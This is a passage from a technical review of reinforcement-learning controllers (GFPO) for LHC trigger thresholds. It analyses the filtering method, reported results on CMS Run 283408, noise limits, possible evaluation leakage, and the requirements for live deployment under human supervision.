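| Rate (kHz) | GFPO-F, $\lambda_1=0.3$ | GFPO-FR, $\lambda_1=0.3$ | GFPO-F, $\lambda_1=0.02$ | GFPO-FR, $\lambda_1=0.02$ |
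|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | −1.12 | 0 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.92 | −0.09 | −1.41 |
| 104 | −0.19 | 0.46 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 108 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight, both versions favour the target rate, but only GFPO-FR also reinforces 104 kHz. With the lower weight, GFPO-F favours 104 kHz, whereas GFPO-FR favours 104 and 108 kHz almost equally and discourages the target rate. Both stay inside the band, but GFPO-FR tends more strongly towards the band's upper edge.

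### What happens if nothing is feasible

Chen tells Castel that GFPO first identifies which sampled actions are acceptable, then compares those to find the best. It works this way when enough candidates are feasible. When none are, the rules in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* still fill the group. GFPO-F ignores feasibility, and GFPO-FR takes the actions closest to being feasible. Both rules still update the policy, so it learns from infeasible actions.

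In Group B, filtering alone does not prevent the policy from moving the wrong way. With the low rate weight, both filters give their highest advantage to 121 kHz, the worst of the three candidates they kept, while GRPO gives it an advantage close to zero. The filters do prevent the policy from learning to choose 142 kHz, so the damage is smaller.

One can estimate how much the filter shrinks the update by multiplying each candidate's advantage by its rate and summing. If all six candidates start with equal probability, this sum is proportional to the change in the average rate after a small update. For the low weight, the sum is 59 under GRPO and 11 under GFPO, so the filter reduces the push away from the band by about four fifths. For the higher weight, the sums are −62 and −11, so the filter weakens a useful correction towards the band by about the same fraction. In a group without feasible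 candidates, the filter therefore mainly makes the update smaller, whether the update moves the rate towards the band or away from it.

The same problem can occur when a group has some feasible candidates but fewer than the filter keeps. Suppose a group contains only the last three candidates of group A, at 107, 113 and 125 kHz. A filter that keeps three discards none of them. With a rate weight of 0.02, the advantages are −0.91, −0.49 and 1.39, so training discourages the one feasible candidate and reinforces the one furthest from the band. Keeping fewer candidates would make this less common but leave fewer to compare.

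Ding and colleagues write that their two variants "enforce background rate feasibility during training". This is a fair description for groups with enough feasible candidates, but it is too strong for the 30% of steps that have none, because the filters can favor feasible actions but cannot create them. The filters also act only during training, so the trained policy chooses its threshold changes without them.

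Skipping the update whenever no candidate is feasible would avoid directly raising the probability of infeasible actions. However, the agent would learn nothing from almost a third of its steps, including those when it most needs to learn how to return to the band. A better option might be to keep the candidates nearest the band but rank them by rate error alone. In group B, the candidates at 112, 116 and 121 kHz would then have advantages of 1.18, 0.09 and −1.27, whatever the weight on the signal. The policy would learn to move towards the band, and signal efficiency would count again as soon as some candidates were feasible.

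### Whether a penalty could do the same

Part of the case for filtering is Chen's argument that established constrained methods do not solve the problem, because the policy still learns from the same actions. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar problem in language models, whose answers kept getting longer even though the reward penalized length.

For one common kind of constraint, the argument is correct and easy to prove. Suppose the program subtracts a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ from the reward of every candidate outside the band. In group B, all six candidates are outside the band, so all six rewards fall by $\mu$. Their average also falls by $\mu$, and their standard deviation stays the same:

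$$\frac{(R_i-\mu)-(\bar R-\mu)}{\sigma}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

A yes-or-no penalty does not change GRPO's advantages when every candidate in a group is infeasible, however large the multiplier becomes, and these are the groups that cause the trouble. The penalty still works in mixed groups. In group A, with a rate weight of 0.02, a penalty of 0.1 would lower the rewards at 113 and 125 kHz to 0.570 and 0.585, below those of all three feasible candidates.

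The argument fails if the penalty grows with the size of the violation. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the distance from the edge of the band, measured in units of the tolerance. That distance is 0.2 at 112 kHz and 3.2 at 142 kHz, so the penalty no longer cancels. In group B, with a rate weight of 0.02, a multiplier of 0.03 on the distance is enough for GRPO to rank all six candidates by closeness to the band. Ding and colleagues' reward already contains a graded penalty of this kind, and raising $\lambda_1$ would strengthen it without a new algorithm.

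Penalties have the practical disadvantage that someone must tune their weight to set the trade-off between kilohertz and percentage points of signal. Filtering requires only a tolerance band and the number of candidates to keep. Shrivastava and colleagues had the same motivation in the original work, describing filtering as a flexible, implicit form of reward shaping that avoids complicated reward formulas.

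But if filtering acts as reward shaping, some of its benefit over GRPO could come from weighting the rate more heavily. Separating the two effects would require training GRPO with several higher rate weights and comparing the best of these agents with GFPO on the same stream. If GFPO still stayed in the band more often at the same signal efficiency, the improvement would have to come from the choice of actions rather than the balance of the reward.

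## Results on simulated and recorded collisions

Ding and colleagues trained their agents on simulated collisions, tested them on simulated streams, and then applied the same policies to Run 283408 without fine-tuning. They tried three kinds of agent (DQN, GRPO and GFPO). The baseline was a PID controller, and the main measure was the in-band fraction. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives these results for the recorded run:

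| Controller | H_T trigger | Gain over PID | AD trigger | Gain over PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.43 | – | 0.41 | – |
| GFPO-F | 0.99 | 56 points | 0.69 | 28 points |
| GFPO-FR | 0.95 | 52 points | 0.61 | 20 points |

The preprint's abstract reports improvements on real data of 56% for the H_T trigger and 28% for the AD trigger. These are percentage-point differences between GFPO-F and PID. The relative increases are 130% and 68%.

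The abstract also reports gains of 48% and 28% in simulation. If these are percentage points too, PID scored at most 0.52 and 0.72 there, because no fraction exceeds 1.

GFPO-F almost never leaves the band on the H_T trigger but is outside it for nearly a third of its steps on the AD trigger. Counting noise doesn't explain this difference if both tests used the same settings. The new autoencoder, whose scores are on a different scale, is a more likely cause.

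GFPO-F scores higher than GFPO-FR on both triggers. This fits GFPO-FR's preference for the upper half of the band.

Measuring how much the filter contributes would require comparing GFPO with unfiltered GRPO on the same stream, but *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives in-band fractions only for PID and the two GFPO variants.

### Two versions of the abstract

The abstract that Ding and colleagues published on the ICML website has different numbers from the preprint's.

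| | ICML abstract | Preprint abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, in-band gain, H_T | 38% | 48% |
| Simulation, in-band gain, AD | 30% | 28% |
| Simulation, signal gain while in band | up to 5% | up to 2% |
| Run 283408, in-band gain, H_T | 40% | 56% |
| Run 283408, in-band gain, AD | 25% | 28% |
| Run 283408, signal gain | 1% on both triggers | on both triggers, no figure |

Neither abstract explains the change. The ICML numbers do not match those of GFPO-FR, which gained 52 and 20 points on the recorded run. A stronger baseline in the ICML version could not explain all the differences either, because the AD gain in simulation is higher in that version.

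Three of the four in-band gains are larger in the preprint than in the ICML version, while the signal gain in simulation is smaller. The team may have retrained the agents with more weight on the rate, which would explain both differences, or changed the tolerance band. The ICML version is probably older, since conference websites often show the abstract from the original submission. If the PID baseline stayed the same, the earlier agent was in band 83% of the time on the H_T trigger, compared with 99% for the later one. This 16-point difference suggests that the result depends heavily on settings.

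### The effect on signal efficiency

According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, the agents raised the overall top-quark efficiency of the H_T trigger by 0.2 to 0.35 percentage points on Run 283408. The efficiency for Higgs decays to four b quarks, counted only while the rate was in band, fell by about 2 percentage points. GFPO-F showed a similar decrease on the AD trigger. The preprint's abstract mentions only a gain on both triggers.

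The fixed threshold initially keeps 86.0% of top-quark pairs but only 11.3% of Higgs decays, so a loss of two percentage points is large for the Higgs decays. Relative to those initial efficiencies, the agents would keep at most 0.4% more top-quark pairs and 18% fewer Higgs decays.

The abstract's claim may refer to both signals together. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists a combined signal efficiency on the H_T trigger of 65.6% for Ding and colleagues and 65.4% for Emami and colleagues, apparently the PID baseline. On the AD trigger, the figures are 58.0% and 57.3%. Software seems to have extracted these entries, and they do not identify the GFPO variant, so they are weaker evidence than the survey's figures.

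If the separate efficiencies are close to 86% for top-quark pairs and 11% for Higgs decays, a combined efficiency of 65.4% would mean that top-quark pairs carry roughly 70% of the weight. The top-quark gain alone would then account for the whole combined gain of 0.2 points, and the overall efficiency for Higgs decays would have hardly changed.

This is compatible with a fall of 2 points while in band, because PID's in-band average covers 43% of the run and GFPO-F's covers 99%. If the efficiency for Higgs decays rose steadily from 10% to 14% during the run, and PID was in band mainly in the second half, its in-band average would be about 13%. A controller in band throughout would average 12%, even if both used identical thresholds. A fairer comparison would include only steps when both controllers were in band.

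Since no controller can gain much signal on a single path, the case for the agent rests on the stability of the rate.

### The highest score that counting noise allows

A controller without foresight chooses its threshold before it sees the events that determine its score. The best it can do is to put the true rate exactly on target. The measured rate still fluctuates, so the expected in-band fraction is at most about

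$$p_{\max}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_B}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

Here $\delta_B$ is the tolerance, $\sigma$ is the counting noise in the measured rate, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a tolerance of 10 kHz and the 14 kHz of noise in batches of 20,000 events, the formula gives 52%. The exact figure is 56%, because a batch with exactly 45 or 55 accepted events counts as in band.

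The table compares this limit with simple feedback controllers that correct either 40% or all of each measured error. Under the table's assumptions, pileup would halve the rate over the run if the threshold stayed fixed.

| Target | Events per batch | Tolerance | Perfect threshold | Correcting 40% | Correcting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 20,000 | 10% of target | 56% | 51% | 42% |
| 0.25% | 50,000 | 10% of target | 74% | 66% | 57% |
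| 0.25% | 20,000 | 36% of target | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.25% | 50,000 | 23% of target | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 10% of target | over 99% | 99% | 98% |

In the first row, PID's scores of 0.43 and 0.41 are unremarkable, since a controller that fully corrects every error scores 0.42. A perfect threshold scores only 0.56. GFPO-F's 0.99 would then be far above the limit, and both AD results (0.69 and 0.61) would also exceed it, although 0.61 could do so by chance.

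A controller can score 0.99 in the last three rows without foresight. But simple feedback scores at least 0.93, so PID's 0.43 is hard to explain. With a tolerance of 36%, even a fixed threshold would be in band about 70% of the time.

No row fits both the 0.43 and the 0.99. The drift in this run is so slow that a reasonable feedback controller should come close to the noise limit, which leaves a learning agent little room to improve on it.

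The score of 0.99 also limits the batch size. A single pass through the run needs at least 67 steps to give a fraction that rounds to 0.99, since one miss in 66 steps rounds to 0.98. Run 283408 has 1.99 million events, so batches that do not overlap could contain at most about 30,000 each. With a target of 0.25%, a score of 0.99 without foresight would then require a tolerance of about 30 kHz or more. Averaging over several trained agents would relax the limit on batch size, because the average can fall between the fractions possible in a single pass.

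### Which settings fit the published errors

Wizwand also lists the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance of the measured rate from the target, above or below. Some entries are for agents that the team fine-tuned at test time, which normally means training them further on the new data.

| Test | Trigger | PID baseline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 20% of events held out | H_T | 0.029 | 0.004 |
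| Simulation, 20% of events held out | AD | 2 | 0.3 |
| Recorded collisions | H_T | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Recorded collisions | AD | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Recorded collisions, fine-tuned | H_T | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Recorded collisions, fine-tuned | AD | 0.035 | 0.021 |

The site gives no units, but the errors and in-band fractions imply a tolerance. If errors follow a normal distribution, an in-band fraction of 0.43 means the edge of the band is 0.57 standard deviations from the target, and one standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAE. For PID on the H_T trigger, the tolerance is $0.57\times1.25\times0.033$, or about 0.024. PID on the AD trigger also gives 0.024. The agent on the AD trigger gives 0.028 if the entry refers to GFPO-F and 0.024 if it refers to GFPO-FR. The agent's H_T result fits less well, at 0.039 or 0.030.

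If the unit is a percentage of all events, the target is 0.25 and a tolerance of 10% of that is 0.025, very close to most of these values. This suggests that Ding and colleagues kept the 100 kHz target of Emami and colleagues and used a band from 90 to 110 kHz, the range marked on the earlier plots. The score of 0.99 had seemed to rule out this combination of target and band.

The PID errors also fit this explanation. With batches of 20,000 events, counting noise alone would produce an MAE of 0.028 even if the threshold were perfect. PID's MAEs on recorded data, 0.033 and 0.035, are only slightly higher, so the controller was following the drift about as well as feedback can. This would also resolve the apparent conflict with Emami and colleagues. Their PD controller kept only the trend of the rate within the band, while the in-band fraction counts each batch that scatters outside the band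 as a miss.

By contrast, the agent's errors are implausibly small. An MAE of 0.012 is less than half of what counting noise should produce. In simulation, the MAE of 0.004 corresponds to 1.6 kHz, while a single accepted event in a batch of 20,000 represents 2 kHz. The agent would have had to get the number of accepted events right to within about one in most batches, which no controller can do for events it has not seen.

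These inferences depend on the assumed unit and on a list with at least one suspicious entry. Fine-tuning the agent should not affect the PID baseline, and the baseline's error on the AD trigger is 0.035 both times. But its error on the H_T trigger falls from 0.033 to 0.003. The figure on the site may be missing a digit, or the fine-tuned test may cover a different part of the run. If 0.003 is correct, PID beat the fine-tuned agent on the H_T trigger. If the true value is 0.033, fine-tuning reduced the agent's error on that trigger from 0.012 to 0.007 but made almost no difference on the AD trigger.

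### How an agent could exceed the limit

One possible explanation is that the agent saw the events that determined its score. If the test checked candidate thresholds against stored events, as training does, or applied each new threshold to the batch the agent had just observed, the agent could adjust to random fluctuations in those events. The ideal controller of Emami and colleagues does this deliberately, to test cost functions. The survey's formulas correctly base the reward on the rate at the step after the action, but this prevents the problem only if that rate comes from new events.

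Overlapping batches would have a similar effect. Suppose the program measures the rate over the latest 20,000 events but advances by only 4,000 at each step. Four fifths of the events in the next measurement would then already be known. The agent's inputs include a summary of recent trigger scores, so it could partly predict how many of those events would pass a new threshold. PID uses only the measured rate, so it would benefit less.

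Averaging the rate over several batches reduces the noise without any foresight. A score of 0.99 with a 10 kHz tolerance would require averaging over about 13 batches of 20,000 events, or more than two hours of the run. But averaging would help PID too. A feedback controller's errors largely cancel over time, because it responds to a rate that is too high by lowering the next one. A controller that corrects 40% of each error would have an average error of about 2 kHz over 13 batches, so it would almost always be in band.

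PID could still do badly if it received the averaged rate, because the average responds late to each correction. With an average over 13 batches, the largest stable correction falls from twice the measured error to about 0.38 times the error, and a controller with a higher gain would overshoot repeatedly. Averaging could therefore produce both the agent's score of 0.99 and PID's 0.43, but only if the team had not retuned PID for the averaged rate.

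Poor tuning could also explain the gap if the target was higher. The background rate falls by a roughly constant percentage for each GeV added to the threshold, so a 1 GeV change shifts the rate by about twenty times as many kHz at a 5% target as at 0.25%. Controller gains carried over from the lower target would therefore make the controller unstable. A grid search like the one Ding used for her earlier PD controller should have ruled out those gains if it used the same target and batches as the final test.

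If the band is narrow and the batches are separate, PID is a fair baseline, but the agent could reach its score only with information about the events being scored. If the band is wide, the target is higher or the rates are averaged, the agent's score is plausible, but a well-tuned PID controller should have come close to it. So the 56-point gap probably does not measure how much better a learned policy follows the drift.

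Shuffling the events of Run 283408 before the replay would test whether the agent uses the events on which it is scored. Shuffling removes the drift, so the best policy is to find the right threshold and keep it. With a 10 kHz tolerance and separate batches of 20,000 events, a controller that cannot see the scored events in advance should not score much above 56%. An agent that still scored 99% would have to be using them.

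### How much one run can establish

Chance can shift a score over 100 batches by about 5 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the differences between PID and the agents. However, a flaw in the comparison would affect every batch, so testing more batches from the same replay would not reveal it.

The ranking of the two filters is less certain. On the H_T trigger, scores of 0.99 and 0.95 correspond to one miss and five misses in 100 batches. If none of the misses coincide, two equally good controllers would produce a split at least this uneven by chance about 22% of the time. On the AD trigger, the difference of 8 points is only slightly larger than its uncertainty of about 7 points. GFPO-F leads on both triggers, as its design would suggest, but another run could reverse the order.

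The successful transfer from simulation to recorded data is informative mainly for the H_T trigger, which calculates the same quantity in both cases. Ding and colleagues call the test, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of reinforcement learning for trigger control on real LHC collision data. It covers one detector on one day in 2016, while pileup declined slowly. It does not show whether the agent would cope with a fill that begins at a pileup of 60, a sudden detector fault or luminosity levelling. Testing it on a few shorter runs from the same public release could answer part of that question.

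### Other data and reproduction

Wizwand lists one test outside physics, on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. The task is to detect unusual periods that people have marked in time series such as server loads and sensor readings. The site lists F1 scores of 21.6 for Ding and colleagues and 5.9 for Emami and colleagues, presumably out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found.

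The agent did better than the feedback controller, but its score of 21.6 is low. It could mean, for example, that about one alarm in five was correct and that the agent found about one anomaly in five. Holding the alarm rate steady does not improve how well the anomaly score separates unusual periods from normal ones. The result therefore only weakly supports the wider uses that Chen discussed with Castel, such as limiting alerts in cybersecurity and fraud detection.

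No independent group appears to have reproduced the results on Run 283408. The preprint announces a code repository, and the event data are public. The preprint's Hugging Face page links to one data set but no trained models, so an outside group may have to train its own agents. The group could check the PID baseline without any training by replaying the run with a range of gains and comparing the best in-band fraction with the reported 0.43.

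## What use in a running experiment would require

No experiment appears to have adopted GFPO for its trigger, and there was little time to try it. The LHC's operators dumped the last beams on 27 June 2026, five days after the preprint appeared, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026).

In the live version that Emami and colleagues sketch, Level-1 would send the agent a record of its recent decisions at regular intervals, and the agent would send back the thresholds for the next batch. Several things that are easy in a replay would be difficult live.

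### Counting events that the trigger rejects

A live trigger deletes the events it rejects, so unlike the replay, it cannot show how many more events a looser threshold would accept.

A lack of rejected events would affect the finished policy as well as its training. One of the policy's inputs is a summary of the latest events, including rejected ones in the replay. If a live system built the summary from accepted events alone, every H_T value in it would be above the threshold, and the policy would receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

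One remedy is to estimate rates from random samples. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) uses about nine million events that LHCb recorded with almost no selection. If a trigger accepts one event in 400, a sample of that size contains 22,500 accepted events, which gives the rate estimate a statistical spread of 0.7%. LHCb can collect such a sample in about half a second because it reads out its whole detector at every crossing. The public CMS stream, at 34 events a second, would take three days. Raising that stream to 1,000 events a second would use 1% of Level-1's capacity, and collecting the sample would still take two and a half hours.

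Counters in the Level-1 electronics would be much faster, because they register every event without reading it out. Fifty counters could record how many events exceed 181 GeV, 182 GeV and so on up to 230 GeV. A one-second count at the target rate would be precise to 0.3%. A simpler version would run a few copies of a trigger path with different thresholds and interpolate between their rates. CMS already runs its anomaly-detection triggers at five thresholds, from very loose to very tight.

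With such counters, a single path hardly needs a learning agent. A simple program could look up which threshold would have given 100 kHz in the last second and apply it for the next second, with no gains to tune and no model to train. An agent for a single path would have to beat this program, which is a much stronger baseline than a PID controller that receives only one rate.

Counters are less useful for several paths, because some events pass more than one. If two paths accept 60 kHz each, their combined rate can be anything from 60 to 120 kHz. With 50 possible thresholds per path, counting the overlap for every combination takes 2,500 counters for two paths and 125,000 for three. A live controller for a whole menu would therefore probably need counters for the individual rates and random samples for the overlaps.

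### Microseconds for events, seconds for thresholds

Level-1 must accept or reject each event within microseconds, but changing a threshold only means replacing a stored number. Filimonov (2025) describes the upgraded ATLAS trigger, which will pass complete events to 48 processors in turn, one every 25 nanoseconds. Each processor will therefore have 1.2 microseconds before its next event arrives. The algorithms will compare jets and other objects with configurable thresholds, which can be changed without new circuits.

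The agent can run on an ordinary computer beside this system. Because it acts only between batches, it is hardly affected by the short decision time of hardware triggers, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* mentions as an obstacle to deployment.

How often the agent should act depends on drift and counting noise. The assumptions in the table are an accepted rate of 100 kHz and a drift that would halve that rate over the 16.5 hours of Run 283408.

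| Time between updates | Accepted events | Counting noise | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 10 seconds | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 minute | 6 million | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 10 minutes | 60 million | 0.01% | 0.7% |

All of these errors are tiny compared with a 10% tolerance. For ordinary beam decay, an update every minute or even every ten minutes would be enough. Faster updates are useful mainly when something goes wrong in the detector.

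The agent would need some changes for these conditions. With steps of 1 GeV, the true rate can be up to 2 kHz off target. This hardly matters in the replay, but it would be the largest error in a live system with one-second updates. Steps of 0.1 GeV would reduce this error to at most 0.2 kHz. The policy would also need retraining, because training on very noisy counts favours weaker corrections than a live trigger would need. Simulating 30 million events for every step is impractical, but retraining could use counts drawn from a model of how the H_T distribution changes with pileup.

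### Networks that already judge events

The anomaly-detection networks in the Level-1 triggers of ATLAS and CMS give each event a score, whereas the GFPO agent sets the score an event needs to pass the trigger.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes two such networks. AXOL1TL scores the list of particles and jets that Level-1 reconstructed. CICADA works at an earlier stage and scores an image-like map of the energy in the calorimeter. To make them fast enough, the collaboration kept only the encoder of AXOL1TL's autoencoder and replaced CICADA's original network with a smaller one trained to imitate it. Each takes 50 to 80 nanoseconds to score an event.

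In 2024, the two networks selected more than four billion events for permanent storage. Almost 740 million of these, or about 18%, would have passed no other Level-1 path. Conventional triggers would also have selected the rest. The collaboration notes that the networks tend to prefer events with many particles and a high H_T, which other paths usually keep.

These results show that a neural network can work in a live trigger and that automatic threshold control is needed, but not that such control would work. The CMS Collaboration warns that changes in pileup or detector response can shift the anomaly scores, so the networks need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. It also says that working points with controlled rates made live operation viable.

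A threshold controller could compensate for shifts between retrainings, but each retraining might change the scale of the scores. The controller could instead set the fraction of events to accept, such as the top 0.25%, with the counters converting that fraction to a score. The same policy could then continue with the new network.

### Many paths, one budget

The same CMS note compares the two networks with a Level-1 system of 141 purpose-built algorithms that share one budget. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, Ding and colleagues see joint control as the next step. A single policy would change all the thresholds together, and the GFPO filter would check the total rate.

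This is harder than it sounds because the changes to different paths tend to cancel. If a single path accepts 100 kHz and the policy picks at random from five steps, which change the rate by −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8%, the candidates' total rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 kHz. If 100 non-overlapping paths accept 1 kHz each and the policy picks a step for each path independently, the total can still change by up to 8 kHz, but its standard deviation is only 0.57 kHz.

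If the total rate is inside the band, nearly every candidate will be feasible, and the filter will remove little. If the total rate is 3 kHz outside the band, a group of 16 or even 1,000 candidates will almost certainly contain no feasible one. A policy that takes the total rate as an input can learn to move all the thresholds in the same direction, but the filter could not help it learn this at the start of training. Adding an action that loosens or tightens the whole menu at once could solve this problem.

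Assigning credit to individual steps is another difficulty, because each candidate has a single advantage that applies to all 100 of its steps. If 99 steps were good and one was bad, training would reinforce the bad one too. Only comparing many candidates would separate the bad step from the good ones.

LHCb already has a tool that sets many thresholds together, without reinforcement learning. Its first-stage software trigger reduces about 30 million events a second to about one million. Evans and colleagues tune 16 thresholds, which affect 35 trigger paths, to suit 80 kinds of particle decay. The cost function is a weighted sum of squared shortfalls in efficiency, the same form as in LHCb's published formula for its hardware trigger. If the total rate exceeds the limit, the tool reduces every efficiency in the sum:

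$$\varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i^{\text{sim}} & \text{if } R\le R_{\max}\\[1ex] \varepsilon_i^{\text{sim}}\cdot\dfrac{R_{\max}}{R} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon_i^{\text{sim}}$ is the efficiency for decay $i$ in simulation, $R$ is the total rate and $R_{\max}$ is the limit. If the limit is 1 million events a second and the rate is 1.2 million, an efficiency of 60% counts as only 50%. Exceeding the limit by 20% therefore increases the adjusted efficiency only if the simulated efficiencies rise by more than 20%. This is unlikely, because when the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 1.2 million, an increase of 50%, average efficiency rose by only around 30%.

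This penalty has an advantage over the reward of Ding and colleagues because it does not require choosing a weight between rate and signal. It also ignores rates below the limit, where the only harm is lost efficiency.

The tool searches with Adam, an algorithm that repeatedly estimates how the function it is minimizing changes with each threshold, then adjusts all the thresholds to reduce it. Each step takes six evaluations per threshold, or 96 for all 16, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of thresholds. A full grid with ten values per threshold would contain $10^{16}$ combinations. The thresholds can take only certain values, spaced widely enough that the tool does not tune them to statistical noise.

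LHCb used the resulting thresholds to collect data in 2024. Compared with hand-chosen defaults, they increased average signal efficiency by about 30% for beauty decays and 70% for charm and semileptonic decays, while reducing the rate by 200,000 events a second. These efficiency gains are far larger than any Ding and colleagues report. They come from dividing the rate better between paths, which a controller for a single path cannot do.

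The LHCb team runs its tool offline and reruns it when the menu or the running conditions change, so the tool does not follow changes during a fill. LHCb can tolerate this more easily than ATLAS or CMS because it stores the output of its first stage on disk and may process it days or weeks later. A rate slightly above the limit fills the disk faster but does not immediately block new events.

An experiment could combine such a tool with simple feedback. Evans and colleagues produce sets of thresholds for different rate limits. They prefer Adam partly because it can start from an earlier solution, so neighbouring sets tend to be similar. A controller could move smoothly between these sets to hold the total rate steady, adjusting only one number however many paths the menu had. A joint GFPO agent would have to outperform this combination to justify its extra complexity.

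People must decide how much each measurement matters, because no algorithm can. The LHCb collaboration chose the 80 decays and usually gives them equal weight. According to Hunter (2024), the later stages of its trigger contain around 4,000 paths, written by hundreds of people, with tens of thousands of parameters. Hunter equates their share of the output with a storage budget in Swiss francs. An agent that tuned all the paths jointly would need a reward that all these people accept.

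### Recording which threshold applied

To measure how often a process occurs, physicists divide the number of events they observe by the fraction that the trigger should have kept. If the threshold changes, so does this fraction, and they need an average over the whole period:

$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{\sum_i L_i\,\varepsilon(c_i,\mu_i)}{\sum_i L_i}$$

In interval $i$, $L_i$ is the integrated luminosity (a measure of the number of collisions), $c_i$ is the threshold and $\mu_i$ is the pileup. Suppose a trigger keeps 11% of the Higgs decays in the first half of a fill and 14% in the second, but 60% of the collisions take place in the first half. The correct average, weighted by collisions, is 12.2%. Using 12.5%, the average over time, would make the result 2.4% too low.

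Analysts could avoid the problem by applying the highest threshold of the fill to all events afterwards, but this would discard the events gained by adapting the threshold.

Storing the thresholds with each event, at four bytes for each of 141 paths, would add 564 bytes to an event of 1.5 megabytes, or 0.04%. The experiment also needs a separate list of all thresholds and the times they changed, because the average must include intervals in which no event of interest passed.

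CMS and ATLAS already divide their data into short blocks, about 23 seconds long at CMS and typically a minute at ATLAS. If the controller changed thresholds only between blocks, a ten-hour fill at CMS would have at most about 1,600 different settings. Analysts could simulate the events once for all of these settings, keep each event's H_T or anomaly score, and apply the recorded thresholds later, much as the replay does.

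Emami and colleagues list this bookkeeping among the questions that remain before a trigger can run autonomously. For a learning agent, the record should also include the policy's version and inputs, so that physicists can reproduce each decision. ATLAS prefers to keep its main thresholds constant across years, which suggests that many analysts would accept this extra work only for paths where the gain is clear.

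### Supervision and fallback settings

The limits on step size and threshold range prevent sudden large changes, but they allow a series of small errors in the same direction. GFPO's filter cannot stop such a series because it acts only during training. Hardware counters would allow a similar check during operation. Before applying a new threshold, the program could look up the rate that threshold would have given over the last few seconds and block the change if the rate was outside the band.

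The system also needs fallback thresholds for when the agent fails. A table of fixed thresholds for different luminosities, like the prescale columns at CMS, would work. The program could switch to the table if the input data stopped arriving, if pileup went outside the range covered in training, or if the rate stayed outside the band for several updates.

Some problems should go to a person even if the rate looks normal. If part of the calorimeter becomes noisy, the agent can keep the rate steady by raising the H_T threshold, but this loses signal events and hides the fault. An operator would do better to switch off the noisy channels. The control room should therefore receive a warning whenever the threshold moves far from its usual value for the current pileup.

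Emami and colleagues leave open how occasional human intervention would fit into the system. Ding and colleagues' policy takes the last threshold change as one of its inputs, which complicates such intervention. If an operator changes the threshold by 20 GeV, the policy receives a value that its own limited steps could never produce, so the program would have to reset this input.

An experiment could introduce the agent gradually. At first, the agent would only propose thresholds, and physicists would compare them with those in use. It could then control one path with a small share of the budget. If that path normally accepts 1 kHz, an error that doubles its rate adds only 1% to the Level-1 total. The University of Chicago's *An Automated Menu for LHC Data and the Search for Dark Matter* describes the team's earlier plan to start by reproducing the existing, human-made triggers, partly to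 reassure physicists.

### The High-Luminosity LHC

A live test with LHC collisions has to wait until mid-2030, when CERN plans to restart the accelerator. Technicians began moving the computers of the ATLAS High-Level Trigger to the LHCb site in July 2026, and had removed the CMS tracking detector by November. ATLAS and CMS will completely replace their trigger systems, so any controller must fit hardware still being built.

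The new machine will produce between 140 and 200 collisions in every crossing, compared with about 60 in the last run, as CERN announced at the start of the shutdown. With this much pileup, a small error in subtracting the energy of ordinary collisions could change the H_T rate considerably, which strengthens the case for adaptive thresholds.

Two other changes weaken it. The High-Luminosity LHC relies on luminosity levelling, so pileup should stay nearly constant for much of each fill. The CMS Level-1 trigger will also receive tracks for the first time. According to *Overview of HL-LHC CMS L1T* (2023), it will use the tracks to locate the collision points and match jets to those points, which should make it easier to exclude jets from other collisions. The trigger could also supply the number of vertices, which the agent and the autoencoder need as an input but the old Level-1 could not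 provide.

According to the same talk, the new Level-1 can output 750,000 events a second and has 12.5 microseconds for each decision, compared with 100,000 events and about 4 microseconds before. It can therefore accept about one event in 53 instead of one in 400, which would make replays more informative. If one path used the full output rate, a batch of 20,000 events would contain about 375 accepted ones. With a perfect threshold, the measured rate would then be within 10% of the target about 95% of the time, up from 56%.

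The agent might be most useful in the first months after the restart, when the beams and detectors change often and operators have little experience with them. But simulations are also least reliable then, so a policy trained on them would need close supervision.

CMS recorded randomly triggered events in 2024 too, so during the shutdown its members could replay those runs to test the agent at higher pileup and with levelling. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* notes that nobody has yet tested the agent on ATLAS or LHCb data. Engineers could also try out the software that changes and records thresholds while the new detectors measure cosmic rays, although cosmic rays do not reproduce the drift in pileup.

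CERN's five-year Next-Generation Triggers project, which began in January 2024, would be an obvious place for this work. CERN's *Next Generation HEP Triggers Proposal* (2024) covers improvements for both the last run and the High-Luminosity LHC. However, the machine-learning work that Traczyk describes in connection with the project is meant to improve the selection of individual events, and he does not mention learning agents that adjust thresholds.

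### Alert budgets outside physics

In his interview with Castel, Chen suggested similar uses in cybersecurity, fraud detection, clinical systems and industrial monitoring. In each of these, programs raise an alert when a score exceeds a threshold, and people can investigate only so many alerts a day. An agent could adjust the threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable.

The need is real, at least in cybersecurity. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Filigran, which found that false positives, alert fatigue and manual processes drain security teams. But this doesn't show whether GFPO would help. The only known test outside physics was on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, where Ding and colleagues got a low score.

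In one way, these applications are easier than a collider trigger. A bank keeps a record of every transaction, including those that raised no alert, so it can work out how many alerts a lower threshold would have produced. It can also investigate missed cases later, whereas a trigger permanently discards the data from collisions it rejects.

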